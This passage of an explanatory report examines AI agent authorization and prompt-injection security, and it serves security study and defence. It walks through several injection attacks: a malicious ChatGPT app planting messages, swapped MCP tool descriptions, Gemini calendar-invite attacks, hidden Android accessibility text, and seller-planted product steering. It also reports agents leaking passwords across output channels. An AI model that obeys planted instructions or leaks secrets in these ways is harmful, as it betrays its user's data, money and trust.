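The token can identify the agent's software as well as the user. Auth0 describes how a client identifies itself by a web address its developer controls, where the authorization server can look up its name and other details. This establishes which company's software made the request, but not which model was running or which of the employee's tasks led to the request.

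Authorization is optional in MCP, and servers that run on the user's machine normally get their credentials from that machine instead. A connector can therefore follow the protocol without offering any of these protections.

### One request through two services

If the claims service has to get the employee's bank details from a separate payroll service, it can't forward the agent's token, because the payroll service isn't the token's intended audience. MCP also forbids servers from passing on such tokens.

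Token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised as RFC 8693 in 2020, solves this problem. The claims service sends the authorization server the token it received, along with proof of its own identity, and asks for a new token for payroll. The two tokens could contain the following:

| Field | Agent to claims service | Claims service to payroll |
|---|---|---|
| User | The employee | The employee |
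| Current actor | Expense agent | Claims service |
| Earlier actor | None | Expense agent |
| Audience | Claims service | Payroll service |
| Scope | Submit a claim | Read the reimbursement account |
| Expires after | Ten minutes | Two minutes |

The payroll service can now record that the employee's agent started the process and that the claims service made the request on her behalf. But RFC 8693 also permits impersonation. If the authorization server leaves out the actor fields, the token identifies only the employee, so a company can use token exchange without having delegation.

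Even when the chain is complete, the standard includes earlier actors for information only, and payroll must base its decision on the user, the current actor and the token's other main fields. If the company wants to keep agents from reaching payroll indirectly, the authorization server has to apply that rule when the claims service asks for the new token. The server also has to decide how narrow the new scope should be, since the standard doesn't require it to be narrower than the old one.

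The chain also covers only part of the task. When the agent reads the receipt on the phone's screen, no authorization server issues a token, and the phone may keep no record. To reconstruct the whole claim, an auditor would need log entries from the phone, laptop, mailbox and website that share a task identifier. The transaction tokens the IETF is working on would carry such an identifier from service to service, but only within one organisation's systems.

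### Cross App Access and the state of the standards

OAuth normally asks each user to approve each connection. In a company with 1,000 employees and seven connected services, that means up to 7,000 approvals, which can cause approval fatigue. Administrators also have no single place to control which agents can reach company data.

Cross App Access moves this decision to the company's identity provider, the system employees use to log in to their work accounts. MCP's version is an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. mcp.directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* describes the sequence. An employee logs in once, and the agent's client asks the identity provider for access to, say, the claims service. If company policy allows it, the provider uses token exchange to issue an identity assertion, a signed statement of her identity. The client presents this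 to the claims service's authorization server and receives an ordinary access token, without a further consent screen.

The service still sets its own limits. Atlassian, which has the feature in private beta, checks the company's assertion and then issues its own token with its own scopes. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, access policies can also change with an employee's role or group, so a move out of the finance department could end her agent's access to that department's records.

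The scheme works only if the identity provider, the client and the service's authorization server all support it, as Model Context Protocol acknowledges. It also replaces the employee's consent with her employer's, which is reasonable for company records but does not cover her personal bank account. An administrator's mistake can also give thousands of agents too much access at once.

The supporting standards are at different stages:

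| Work | Status |
|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | IETF standard since 2020 |
| OAuth 2.1, on which MCP relies | The July 2026 MCP rules cite an IETF draft |
| MCP authorization | Revised on July 28, 2026, and optional |
| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | Stable since June 18, 2026, with Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta among the adopters |
| Identity assertion grant behind Cross App Access | Still going through the IETF after the MCP extension became stable |
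| OpenID Foundation paper on agent identity | White paper from October 2025, not a standard |
| NIST paper on agent identity and authorization | Concept paper published for comment in February 2026 |

In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) announced the extension's stable release, but Ngiam notes that the grant it relies on is still being standardised. Companies are therefore using a method whose details could still change.

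The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common login standard, concluded in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that existing methods work reasonably well when one agent uses services within one organisation. It found larger gaps where agents work across organisations, keep working without the user or pass authority to other agents. It recommended that agents act under explicitly delegated authority rather than impersonate users. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked in a concept paper how companies should identify agents, authorise them and record their actions. Neither paper requires websites to accept an agent's identity.

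### Passwords the agent never sees

Many websites offer only an ordinary login page, so an agent that needs an account there has to log in as the user. Credential custody makes this safer by keeping the password in software that the model can't read.

In October 2026, the password manager 1Password introduced such a system, which McNeal (2026) describes in *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access*. When the agent reaches a login form, it proves its identity to 1Password with a unique digital key. The user sees which password or one-time code the agent is requesting and why. If the user approves, 1Password enters it directly into the form and removes it once the website has accepted the login. The rest of the user's vault stays encrypted. At launch, the service worked with Meta's Muse and with Grok.

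This prevents the agent from repeating the password in a message or reusing it later. But after login, the agent has a session with all the user's rights, and the session may last for days. Someone who plants instructions in a page the agent reads could misuse that session without learning the password. The agent has also proved its identity only to 1Password, so from the website's side it is still impersonating the user.

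Some tasks don't require the user to share an account with the agent. Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former chief security officer, booked a rental car through an agent without giving it access to his Avis account, according to The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026). He advises people to start with narrow access and not to give agents they are trying out permanent access to email.

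### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

OAuth lets a connector work without users' passwords, but someone still has to store the tokens it uses instead. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

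The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to an investigation by Google's security firm Mandiant. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens customers had issued to let Drift work with their other software. From August 8 to at least August 18, they used the tokens to export customer and support records, which they searched for passwords and keys to other systems. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20.

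The attackers used stolen tokens, so their requests to Salesforce appeared to come from an integration that each customer had approved. The attack didn't depend on any error by the chatbot. A second login factor didn't help, because a program receives its token after login. Audience restriction didn't help either, because the attackers used the tokens at the service that had issued them. Narrower scopes would have reduced the loss. Tying the tokens to a secret key would also have reduced it, unless the attackers had stolen the key too.

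Storing many customers' tokens in one place also means they can all be stolen at once. Suppose 700 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing a token. On average, seven lose one each year, whether they store the tokens separately or with one vendor. If they store them separately and thefts are independent, the number of companies affected in a year will almost never exceed 20. If they use one vendor, all 700 lose their tokens in an average of one year out of a hundred, and attackers have far more reason to target that vendor. Companies whose agents connect to thousands of apps face the same problem if they store the tokens centrally.

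### When the user consents and the owner does not

OAuth works only if the service's operator chooses to support it. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, users let an agent into their accounts, but Amazon objected.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an Assistant that can shop on Amazon in the user's account. It takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Ropes & Gray (2026) report that Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. According to PPC Land, Amazon alleged in its November 2025 complaint that it had put up a technical barrier that August and that Perplexity had released an update within 24 hours to get around it.

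Amazon argues that a store's owner may decide which agents enter and on what terms. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) also objected that hiding the agent interfered with Amazon's handling of security risks, and that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Battle of the robots*, Perplexity replied that it keeps login details on the user's own device, that people may choose their own assistant, and that Amazon was bullying a competitor.

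Courts have disagreed about whose consent counts. On March 9, 2026, a district court barred the Assistant from Amazon because Amazon hadn't authorised it, regardless of what users had permitted. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) summarises the district court's reasoning. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order within days and overturned it on August 4.

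The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The judges held that the Assistant is a tool and that its users gain access through their own computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the Act could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. But they limited the ruling to this statute and these facts, as McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The ruling doesn't prevent Amazon from restricting agents in its terms of service, and it leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws.

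Amazon asked for a rehearing, and the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The case continues in the district court.

Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, on September 20, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent's services. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords because they go into secure storage. Both statements could be true, since Meta's system can store a password that the model never sees.

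The August ruling may not protect Muse. The Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that Comet users reached Amazon through their own computers, but Muse's agent runs on a virtual machine that Meta provides. A court could still decide that the user is the one who gains access, but it would need a further argument.

Amazon also has commercial reasons for its position. An agent that goes straight to a product can bypass Amazon's advertisements, which bring in $68.6 billion a year. Herrera (2026) reported in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* on November 25 that the two companies were negotiating over advertising and search results, but that a deal was not certain. Amazon's case is stronger on security than on advertising, because customers who shop without an agent can also ignore the advertisements.

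The dispute also exposes a weakness in plans for agent identity. Developers gain little by identifying their agents if websites then block them. A user-agent string is a line of text in which a program names itself. Websites can easily block agents that name themselves accurately, but an agent can also give a false name. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is developing signed requests that would make names harder to fake. Developers would still have no reason to sign requests unless websites gave identified agents some access.

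In China, a similar conflict ended without a court ruling when the agent's maker backed down. In December 2025, ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a ZTE phone, where it could operate other companies' apps through the screen. Users soon reported that WeChat was logging them out, and several shopping and payment apps restricted the assistant. ByteDance said the assistant acted only with the user's authorisation and left sensitive steps such as payments to the user. WeChat's side said it had taken no special action and that existing security checks might have been responsible. Within days, ByteDance switched off the assistant's control of WeChat and restricted its use in banking apps, payment apps and some games.

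## Instructions that pass from one application to another

A website can use a valid grant to identify which employee an agent is acting for, but not what led the agent to act. If the agent follows instructions in a stranger's email and changes the employee's bank details on a claims website, the request carries the same token and leaves the same log entry as one the employee asked for.

### The confused deputy and the shared context

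Norm Hardy described this kind of failure in 1988. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates source code. It had permission to write usage statistics in a protected folder, which also held the company's billing records. A user without access to those records told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system had checked only the compiler's permission to write there, not the user's.

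Let $A_D$ be the set of actions a deputy can perform and $A_W$ the set that the writer of its input can perform directly. The actions at risk are

$$a \in A_D \setminus A_W.$$

Every permission a user adds to an agent enlarges this set for everyone whose text the agent reads.

Attackers usually trick a language model through indirect prompt injection. They plant instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "prompt injection" to Simon Willison in September 2022, when the attacker was typically the person typing to the chatbot. In the indirect form, which followed in 2023, the user is the victim. This form also scales easily, because one web page with planted instructions can affect every user whose agent opens it.

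A model chooses its next action based on the text in its context window. When an agent handles an employee's taxi claim, this text includes the employee's request, the finance department's email, the receipt and the results of earlier tool calls. Developers label each part with a role. Their own instructions rank highest, then the user's messages, then tool output. Models are trained to respect this ranking, but nothing enforces it the way an operating system enforces file permissions.

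*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) compares the model with the core of an operating system, which can pass a message from one app to another without interpreting its contents. But a model has to read a message to decide what to do with it, and the contents can change that decision.

A stranger can email the employee but can't submit forms in her name. The agent reads her inbox and submits forms for her, so the stranger's text can reach the claims website through the agent. The agent can't ignore all instructions in emails, because the claim has to follow rules that arrive by email. It must accept a cost code from one message and reject a request in another, although both arrive as ordinary text through the same connector.

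### One ChatGPT app steering another

ChatGPT users can connect third-party apps and use several in one conversation. The catalogue grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 in May 2026. All the apps in a conversation share the conversation's context, so a user can find a flight with one app and have ChatGPT add it to a calendar with another.

Wang and colleagues built two apps to test what else this sharing allows. One finds tourist attractions and is secretly malicious. The other is an honest hotel finder with a single function, which takes a city as its first argument. The attack goes as follows:

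1. The user asks for viewpoints near Tokyo, and the attractions app returns a genuine list.
2. The app also posts a message into the conversation, using a documented function that OpenAI gives to every app. The message states that the user is really going to Osaka.
3. Later, the user asks for hotels. The model calls the hotel app with "Osaka" as the city.
4. The hotel app correctly returns hotels in Osaka, and the user will probably blame that app or the model for the mistake.

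The malicious app cannot call the hotel app. Only the model can, which makes the model the deputy. In a second version, the planted message led the model to call the hotel app at once, without a request from the user. This is more dangerous with apps that send messages or make bookings, but the user is also more likely to notice.

Both versions worked on all six ChatGPT models tested, from o3 to GPT-5.5 Thinking, although one needed different wording. The researchers ran several fresh conversations per model but reported only whether the attack worked, so the results don't show how reliable the attack is. They never submitted the malicious app to OpenAI's store, where a reviewer might have rejected it. They doubt that review would help much, because an app can fetch the text of its messages from its own server after approval.

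The function also accepted two undocumented settings. One gave the app's message the same priority as the developer's instructions, and the other hid the message from the user. The attack worked without either setting. Removing the function would break legitimate apps. Of the 888 apps, 75 use it, for example to have the model write a review sentence after a vocabulary quiz.

GPT-5.5 Thinking resisted every instruction that the researchers placed in structured tool results, but followed those in the app's messages. A model's resistance can therefore depend on which channel the text arrives through.

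The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI on March 9, 2026. OpenAI ruled it out of scope for its bug bounty, under which prompt injection counted as model behaviour rather than a platform flaw. Both undocumented settings still worked in May.

### Tool descriptions from MCP servers

The Model Context Protocol keeps servers apart so that one can't read another's data. But each server supplies descriptions of its tools, and the model reads all of them when deciding which tool to call and how. In the same set of tests, a description containing planted instructions affected the later behaviour of GPT-5.5 Thinking.

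In April 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on an agent connected to two servers, one for WhatsApp and one controlled by the attacker. The attacker's server first offered a harmless tool. After the user approved it, the server replaced the tool's description with one that altered how the agent used WhatsApp, and the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker's number.

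The protocol kept the two servers from communicating directly, but the attack still succeeded because the model had one server's text in its context and was authorized to use the other server. A client can catch this kind of switch by saving the description the user approved and asking for approval again if it changes. That wouldn't help if the description was malicious from the start.

### Calendar invitations that reached home devices

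Anyone who knows a person's email address can usually send them a calendar invitation. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair used such invitations, along with emails and shared documents, to attack Google's Gemini assistants. The invitation contained instructions that Gemini read when the user asked about upcoming events. The 14 attack scenarios included controlling devices in the user's home and starting a video stream without approval.

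A calendar cannot control a boiler or a window, but Gemini had access to both the calendar and the home controls. A stranger with permission only to propose a meeting could therefore affect the house.

Some assistants guard against this by making their plan before they read outside content, so that the content can't add new steps. Brodt and colleagues describe how attackers get around this defence with a delayed trigger. The planted instructions take effect only when a condition is met, such as the user saying thanks, so the action happens in a later turn and seems to be a response to the user. The hotel attack on ChatGPT uses the same delay.

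Google's response included more confirmations for sensitive actions, classifiers that look for planted instructions, and stricter handling of links. Nassi and colleagues had rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical, but with mitigations in place they lowered their ratings to between very low and medium. The ratings are judgments of likelihood and damage, so they don't show how often an attack would still succeed.

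Attacks like this one often pass through several stages, such as entering the assistant's context, being stored in its long-term memory and spreading to another application. Brodt and colleagues examined 36 studies and incidents and divided such attacks into seven stages. At least 15 of the attacks went through four or more stages (the paper's summary gives 21). A filter that checks incoming text protects against only the first stage.

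### Text on an Android phone

Many phone agents read the screen through Android's accessibility data, a structured list of the text and buttons in an app. This data can include text that never appears on the screen. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions planted in this data and elsewhere could divert an agent.

The tests used real phones, two open-source agent frameworks (MobileRun and Mobile-Use) and two models that anyone can download. The agent received an ordinary request, such as summarising a shopping list or today's events. The planted text was an instruction to open the phone's settings, find the build number and include it in the answer. The build number is harmless, but an agent that opens the settings app while summarising a calendar has clearly left its task. An attack counted as successful only if the agent's answer included the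 number.

| Where the planted text was | MobileRun, Gemma 4 | MobileRun, Qwen 3.6 | Mobile-Use, Gemma 4 | Mobile-Use, Qwen 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Pop-up in the same app | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Pop-up from another app | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| Accessibility data, invisible on screen | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Calendar event | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
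| Note | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Contact | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Average | 80% | 49% | 75% | 15% |

Planted text generally worked better in the content the user had asked about than in a pop-up from another app. This makes sense, because the agent has to read a note carefully to summarise it but can dismiss a pop-up as irrelevant. The note is also the least clear-cut test, because the planted text looked like another item on the shopping list, so an agent could reasonably have misunderstood what the user wanted.

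A ninth attack, which changed MobileRun's guide to operating a particular app, succeeded in all 20 runs. The agent's planner treats this guide as advice from its own framework, so an attacker who can edit it doesn't need to put anything deceptive on the screen.

Giving the agent screenshots as well wasn't a dependable defence. With Gemma, the screenshots lowered MobileRun's average from 89% to 62% when the agent planned before acting, but raised it from 85% to 90% when the agent acted directly.

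The zeros in the last column are weak evidence of safety. Each is based on five runs, and an attack that works 30% of the time would fail in all five about one time in six. In the calendar test, the agent never delivered the build number but took at least one unrequested step towards doing so in two of the five runs. The models are also much smaller than those in leading commercial products, so the averages shouldn't be read as estimates for Gemini or Claude. The researchers proposed defences, such as checking any move to another app against the user's request, but haven't tested them across the full set of attacks.

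### Sellers who steer the agent's advice

An attack can also succeed without any action that the user would recognise as wrong. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied sellers who plant instructions in their own product descriptions. The seller has no access to the user's data and gains no new permissions, but the agent has access to the user's notes and preferences and offers advice without being asked.

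The planted text instructs the agent to keep the seller's product at the centre of the comparison, connect it to whatever the user needs, and offer help with the next step, such as a setup checklist. The seller can write this without knowing anything about the user, because the agent fills in the personal reasons from the user's notes.

The researchers tested this with GPT-5 as the assistant, six models playing the user, and three environments for such agents. Each user chose among three products, and the seller's product always met the user's core requirements.

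| Environment | User chose the product, neutral description | User chose the product, planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% |

Personal reasons had the largest effect. In PARE, with GPT-5 playing both the agent and the user, 43.8% of simulated users chose the product when the agent was directed only to favour it. That share was 79.9% when the agent also connected the product to the user's needs, and 34.0% when it instead offered help with next steps. When the correct match was replaced with a wrong one, every simulated user rejected the product, however long the argument was.

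All these users were language models, which may respond to a well-matched argument more readily than people do. GPT-5 is also more than a year old. Some of the products were good choices, so not every changed decision was bad. Users chose inferior products less often, but the planted instructions still persuaded some users.

The study shows that the usual last safeguard, asking the user, can fail. The user approves the purchase after reading accurate facts about a suitable product, but she doesn't learn that the seller wrote the instructions behind the advice. An approval prompt that named the source of the recommendation might help, but only if the software had kept track of it.

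### Success rates by surface

Security researchers use "surface" to mean a setting where an agent encounters hostile text, such as a browser or a coding tool. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports attack results for three surfaces. In the coding and graphical-interface tests, an automated attacker called Shade, from the security firm Gray Swan, made 200 attempts per scenario. The browser tests used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario.

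The table shows the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models reasoned before acting, and only the last row includes safeguards outside the model.

| Model | Coding | Graphical interface | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 of 40 | 7 of 14 | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 8 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 129 |
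| Claude Opus 5 | 13 of 40 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 with safeguards | 4 of 40 | 1 of 14 | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards are probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the browser test, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack had to get past both the probes and the classifier.

Resistance to these attacks improved quickly in 2026. According to VentureBeat, attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, in 17.8% of single attempts in a graphical interface. Within 200 attempts, they succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two percentages match 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. If the scenarios were the same, the number in which attacks succeeded fell from 11 with Opus 4.6 to 1 with Opus 5 in less than six months.

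But a good result on one surface is only weak evidence of a good result on another. Mythos 5 was among the more robust models in the coding test, yet attacks on it succeeded in more than half of the browser scenarios when it had no safeguards. For a task like the taxi claim, in which an agent may use all three surfaces, the weakest one matters most because an attacker can choose where to plant the text.

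Gray Swan's test of indirect injection lets readers compare companies. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. The attacks are designed to cause irreversible harm, such as deleting data or making a payment.

| Model | Attack succeeds within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

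Within 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic helped build this test and ran the comparison, which is a reason for some caution. But it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some.

Few newer figures are available. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the Gray Swan test. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for robustness to indirect injection and 99.99% for direct injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). This gap fits the studies above, in which injections from outside content were also harder to resist. But OpenAI's scores come from a different test, so they don't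 show whether GPT-6 Sol is more or less robust than Opus 5.

### What a small rate means over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose the employee's agent encounters one planted instruction a week. The chance that at least one succeeds in a year is about 10% at Opus 5's rate of 0.2% and about 81% at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1%.

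These figures are probably too high for a single user, because attempts aren't independent. The formula predicts that 3.0% of attacks on Opus 5 and 38% of those on GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed within 15 attempts, but the measured rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. As with an agent that repeats a task, the variation between scenarios matters as well as the average, because every attempt fails in some scenarios while attempts succeed easily in others.

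Opus 5's results in the graphical interface show how much the average success rate can differ from the rate in a single scenario. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%, but all the successes were in one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. If every scenario had the average rate, about two thirds of them would be broken within 200 attempts each. The concentration helps the defender if someone finds that scenario and fixes it, but the 0.54% average is irrelevant to an attacker who already knows it.

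An attacker who doesn't care which user falls for the trick can ignore this complication. If a million agents read the same poisoned page and each has a 0.2% chance of following it, the expected number of hijacked agents is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.002 = 2{,}000,$$

whether or not the outcomes are independent. They would tend to succeed or fail together if the agents ran the same model with similar settings, so the attacker might get almost none or a great many.

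### Whether the problem is nearly solved

After the July results, The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers. It also noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. Both views fit the evidence, because the suggestion about Opus 5 concerns one product against particular attackers, while OpenAI's statement covers every attack on any system that reads outside text.

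The browser result is strong for what it covers, because Anthropic kept the 129 scenarios out of training and a program verified whether each attack had worked. Even so, zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% for similar scenarios, at the 95% confidence level. Attackers also had only ten attempts per scenario. In the graphical interface, where they had 200, they still succeeded in one scenario in 14 with the probes running.

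Fixed sets of attacks tend to make newer models look more secure than they are. People collected the Gray Swan attacks in early 2026 by trying them on the models of that time, so a model released later is tested on attacks that its developer may already have learned to block. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan test because its models' scores were nearly perfect and no longer helped to tell them apart. The company warns that a model can do well on known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

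VentureBeat reported that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment in February, even after 200 attempts. In the July tests, the later Opus 4.8 failed in 38 of 40 coding scenarios when it didn't reason first. The model may have become less robust, the scenarios may have been harder, or Shade may have improved. In any of these cases, the February result was a poor guide to how vulnerable the later model would be.

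Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real attacks. The test attacker practises on the same scenarios used for scoring and gets many tries, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the victim's setup and risks detection with every failure. This argument is reasonable for attacks on a stranger's private configuration. It applies less to popular products, because an attacker can subscribe to the same agent, practise on their own account and send victims only the text that worked. They would still have to guess which applications the victim has connected.

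The largest uncertainty concerns surfaces that the published rates don't cover. The tests by surface cover coding, graphical interfaces and browsers. They give no separate rate for one connected app steering another, for a tool description that changes after approval, or for text in a phone's accessibility data. The Gray Swan test measures irreversible harm, so it wouldn't count cases where an agent steers its user towards a seller's product.

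Published rates also depend heavily on the developer and on the product's safeguards. A company that builds its own agent on Opus 5 through the API doesn't automatically get the safeguards in Anthropic's products, and its results would be closer to the 11 broken browser scenarios than to zero. An agent built on a small open model may have rates closer to those in the Android study.

A current model with its maker's full safeguards would probably ignore most planted emails when handling the taxi claim. That is a large improvement on early 2026, when repeated attempts usually succeeded in a graphical interface. But an employer can't work out the remaining risk from a browser score, because the claim also involves a phone, a mailbox and connectors. To measure that risk, testers would have to plant text in each application in turn, let attackers adapt to the complete product, and record which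 other applications the agent then acted on.

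## Data that leaks between applications, and designs that prevent it

An agent that can both read a mailbox and post to a website can copy a private message to the website. Neither permission alone would allow this leak, so reviewing each permission separately won't show whether the combination is safe.

Tasks like the taxi claim depend on some of these transfers, so developers can't ban every transfer. They can instead limit which permissions an agent holds at the same time, or track each piece of data and control where it goes.

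### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identified three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them by finding the private data and sending it out. Removing any one of these capabilities prevents the theft.

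A single connector can give an agent untrusted content, private data and a way to send that data out. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, as well as private code, and it could publish proposed changes that contained the private material. External communication is easy to overlook, because even loading an image can send data out in the image's web address. Vendors usually fixed the leaks Willison collected by closing the outgoing channel, but they can't do that for users who combine tools from different vendors themselves.

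Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a similar rule. Until agents can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

| Property | In the taxi claim |
|---|---|
| A: processes untrustworthy input | Reads an inbox that any stranger can write to |
| B: has access to sensitive systems or private data | Reads text messages and photos |
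| C: changes state or communicates externally | Submits the form |

A task that needs all three requires human approval or another reliable check. Property C is broader than external communication. For example, the Rule of Two covers an attack in which a planted instruction makes the agent delete the employee's files. The trifecta doesn't cover it, because the attacker receives nothing.

The taxi claim has all three properties, so the developer has to restrict one. The agent needs private data, namely the receipt and the verification code. The developer could limit the agent to emails from the finance department, but it would still have to read the receipt, which is also text that someone else wrote. The most practical choice is to restrict C by having the employee approve the claim before the agent submits it.

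The developer could also split the work into two sessions. One would read the inbox without being able to send anything, and the other would fill in the form without seeing the inbox. The first session would still have to pass the cost code to the second, and if it uses a free-text note, that note can also contain a planted instruction.

An agent's long-term memory can also let content from one task cause a leak in a later one. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and two related agents. In one group of tasks, the user asks the agent to process an email or document that contains a short instruction, such as to include secrets. The agent saves a summary to its memory. When the user asks for a review of some settings in a later session, the saved summary makes the agent more likely to display passwords.

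The later session involves no new untrusted content, so a developer who checks each session separately might find only properties B and C. Treating memory as untrusted fixes this, but an agent that always loads its memory then has property A in every session.

### Leaks without an attacker

Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. An agent can disclose too much even when everyone is honest, for example by attaching a spreadsheet of a month's travel costs to a claim for one taxi ride. It has permission to read the spreadsheet and to send files to the finance department, so neither permission check detects the problem.

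Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that explains what went wrong. Information should follow the norms of the setting it came from. As Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) explain in *Agents That Know Too Much*, whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on the context, the roles of the sender and recipient, and the norms for passing the information on. Secrecy alone doesn't settle it:

| Information | Recipient | Does the disclosure fit the setting? |
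|---|---|---|
| Fare and date | Finance department | Yes, it needs them to repay the employee |
| Pick-up address at a medical clinic | Finance department | Only if the rules require the route |
| Fare and date | A taxi company's advertising partner | No, the employee supplied them for a reimbursement |
| Verification code | Claims website | Yes, the website sent it for this purpose |
| Verification code | A colleague who offers to help | No, the code is meant to prove who is submitting the claim |

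Niu and colleagues tested for such leaks by placing fake passwords and keys, each with a unique marker, in the agent's working folder. A program then searched nine output channels for the markers, including replies, outgoing messages and logs. Of the 406 tasks, 146 concern data that crosses a boundary. In 80 of those, nobody has planted an instruction. They include these three groups:

| Kind of task | Number | How the leak happens |
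|---|---|---|
| Outbound sharing | 22 | The user asks the agent to send an email, upload a file or add a spreadsheet row, and the material it attaches contains passwords |
| Chain of tools | 15 | The agent summarises a project's settings in a document and emails it, copying the passwords into both |
| Spillover | 12 | The agent reads passwords to repair a database connection, then includes them in an unrelated document later in the conversation |

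Across all 146 tasks, the leak rate ranged from 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on NemoClaw, a variant of OpenClaw, to 67.8% for GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw. These figures combine honest requests with attacks, and newer models have replaced both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

A low leak rate can also hide partial leaks. Opus 4.6 had a leak rate of 8.2% on OpenClaw, but its average security score was 0.67, which means that about a third of the secrets, weighted by severity, reached a channel where they didn't belong. On SeClaw, a version with added protections, its leak rate rose to 17.1% but its score improved to 0.94, so whether the protections helped depends on the measure used. Some leaks were less serious because the secret reached only a log on the user's own machine.

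Tighter interfaces can cause leaks too. SeClaw replaced free-form notifications with a tool that has a field for the message body. Niu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had left passwords out of its free-form messages but put the real values into the required fields.

Keeping passwords in software that the model can't read would prevent many of these leaks, but the agent has to read other private data, such as a home address or a salary, to do its job. For such data, Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control, the only mechanism in their survey that covered both leaks from combining pieces of data and leaks that build up over a session.

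### How CaMeL follows one value

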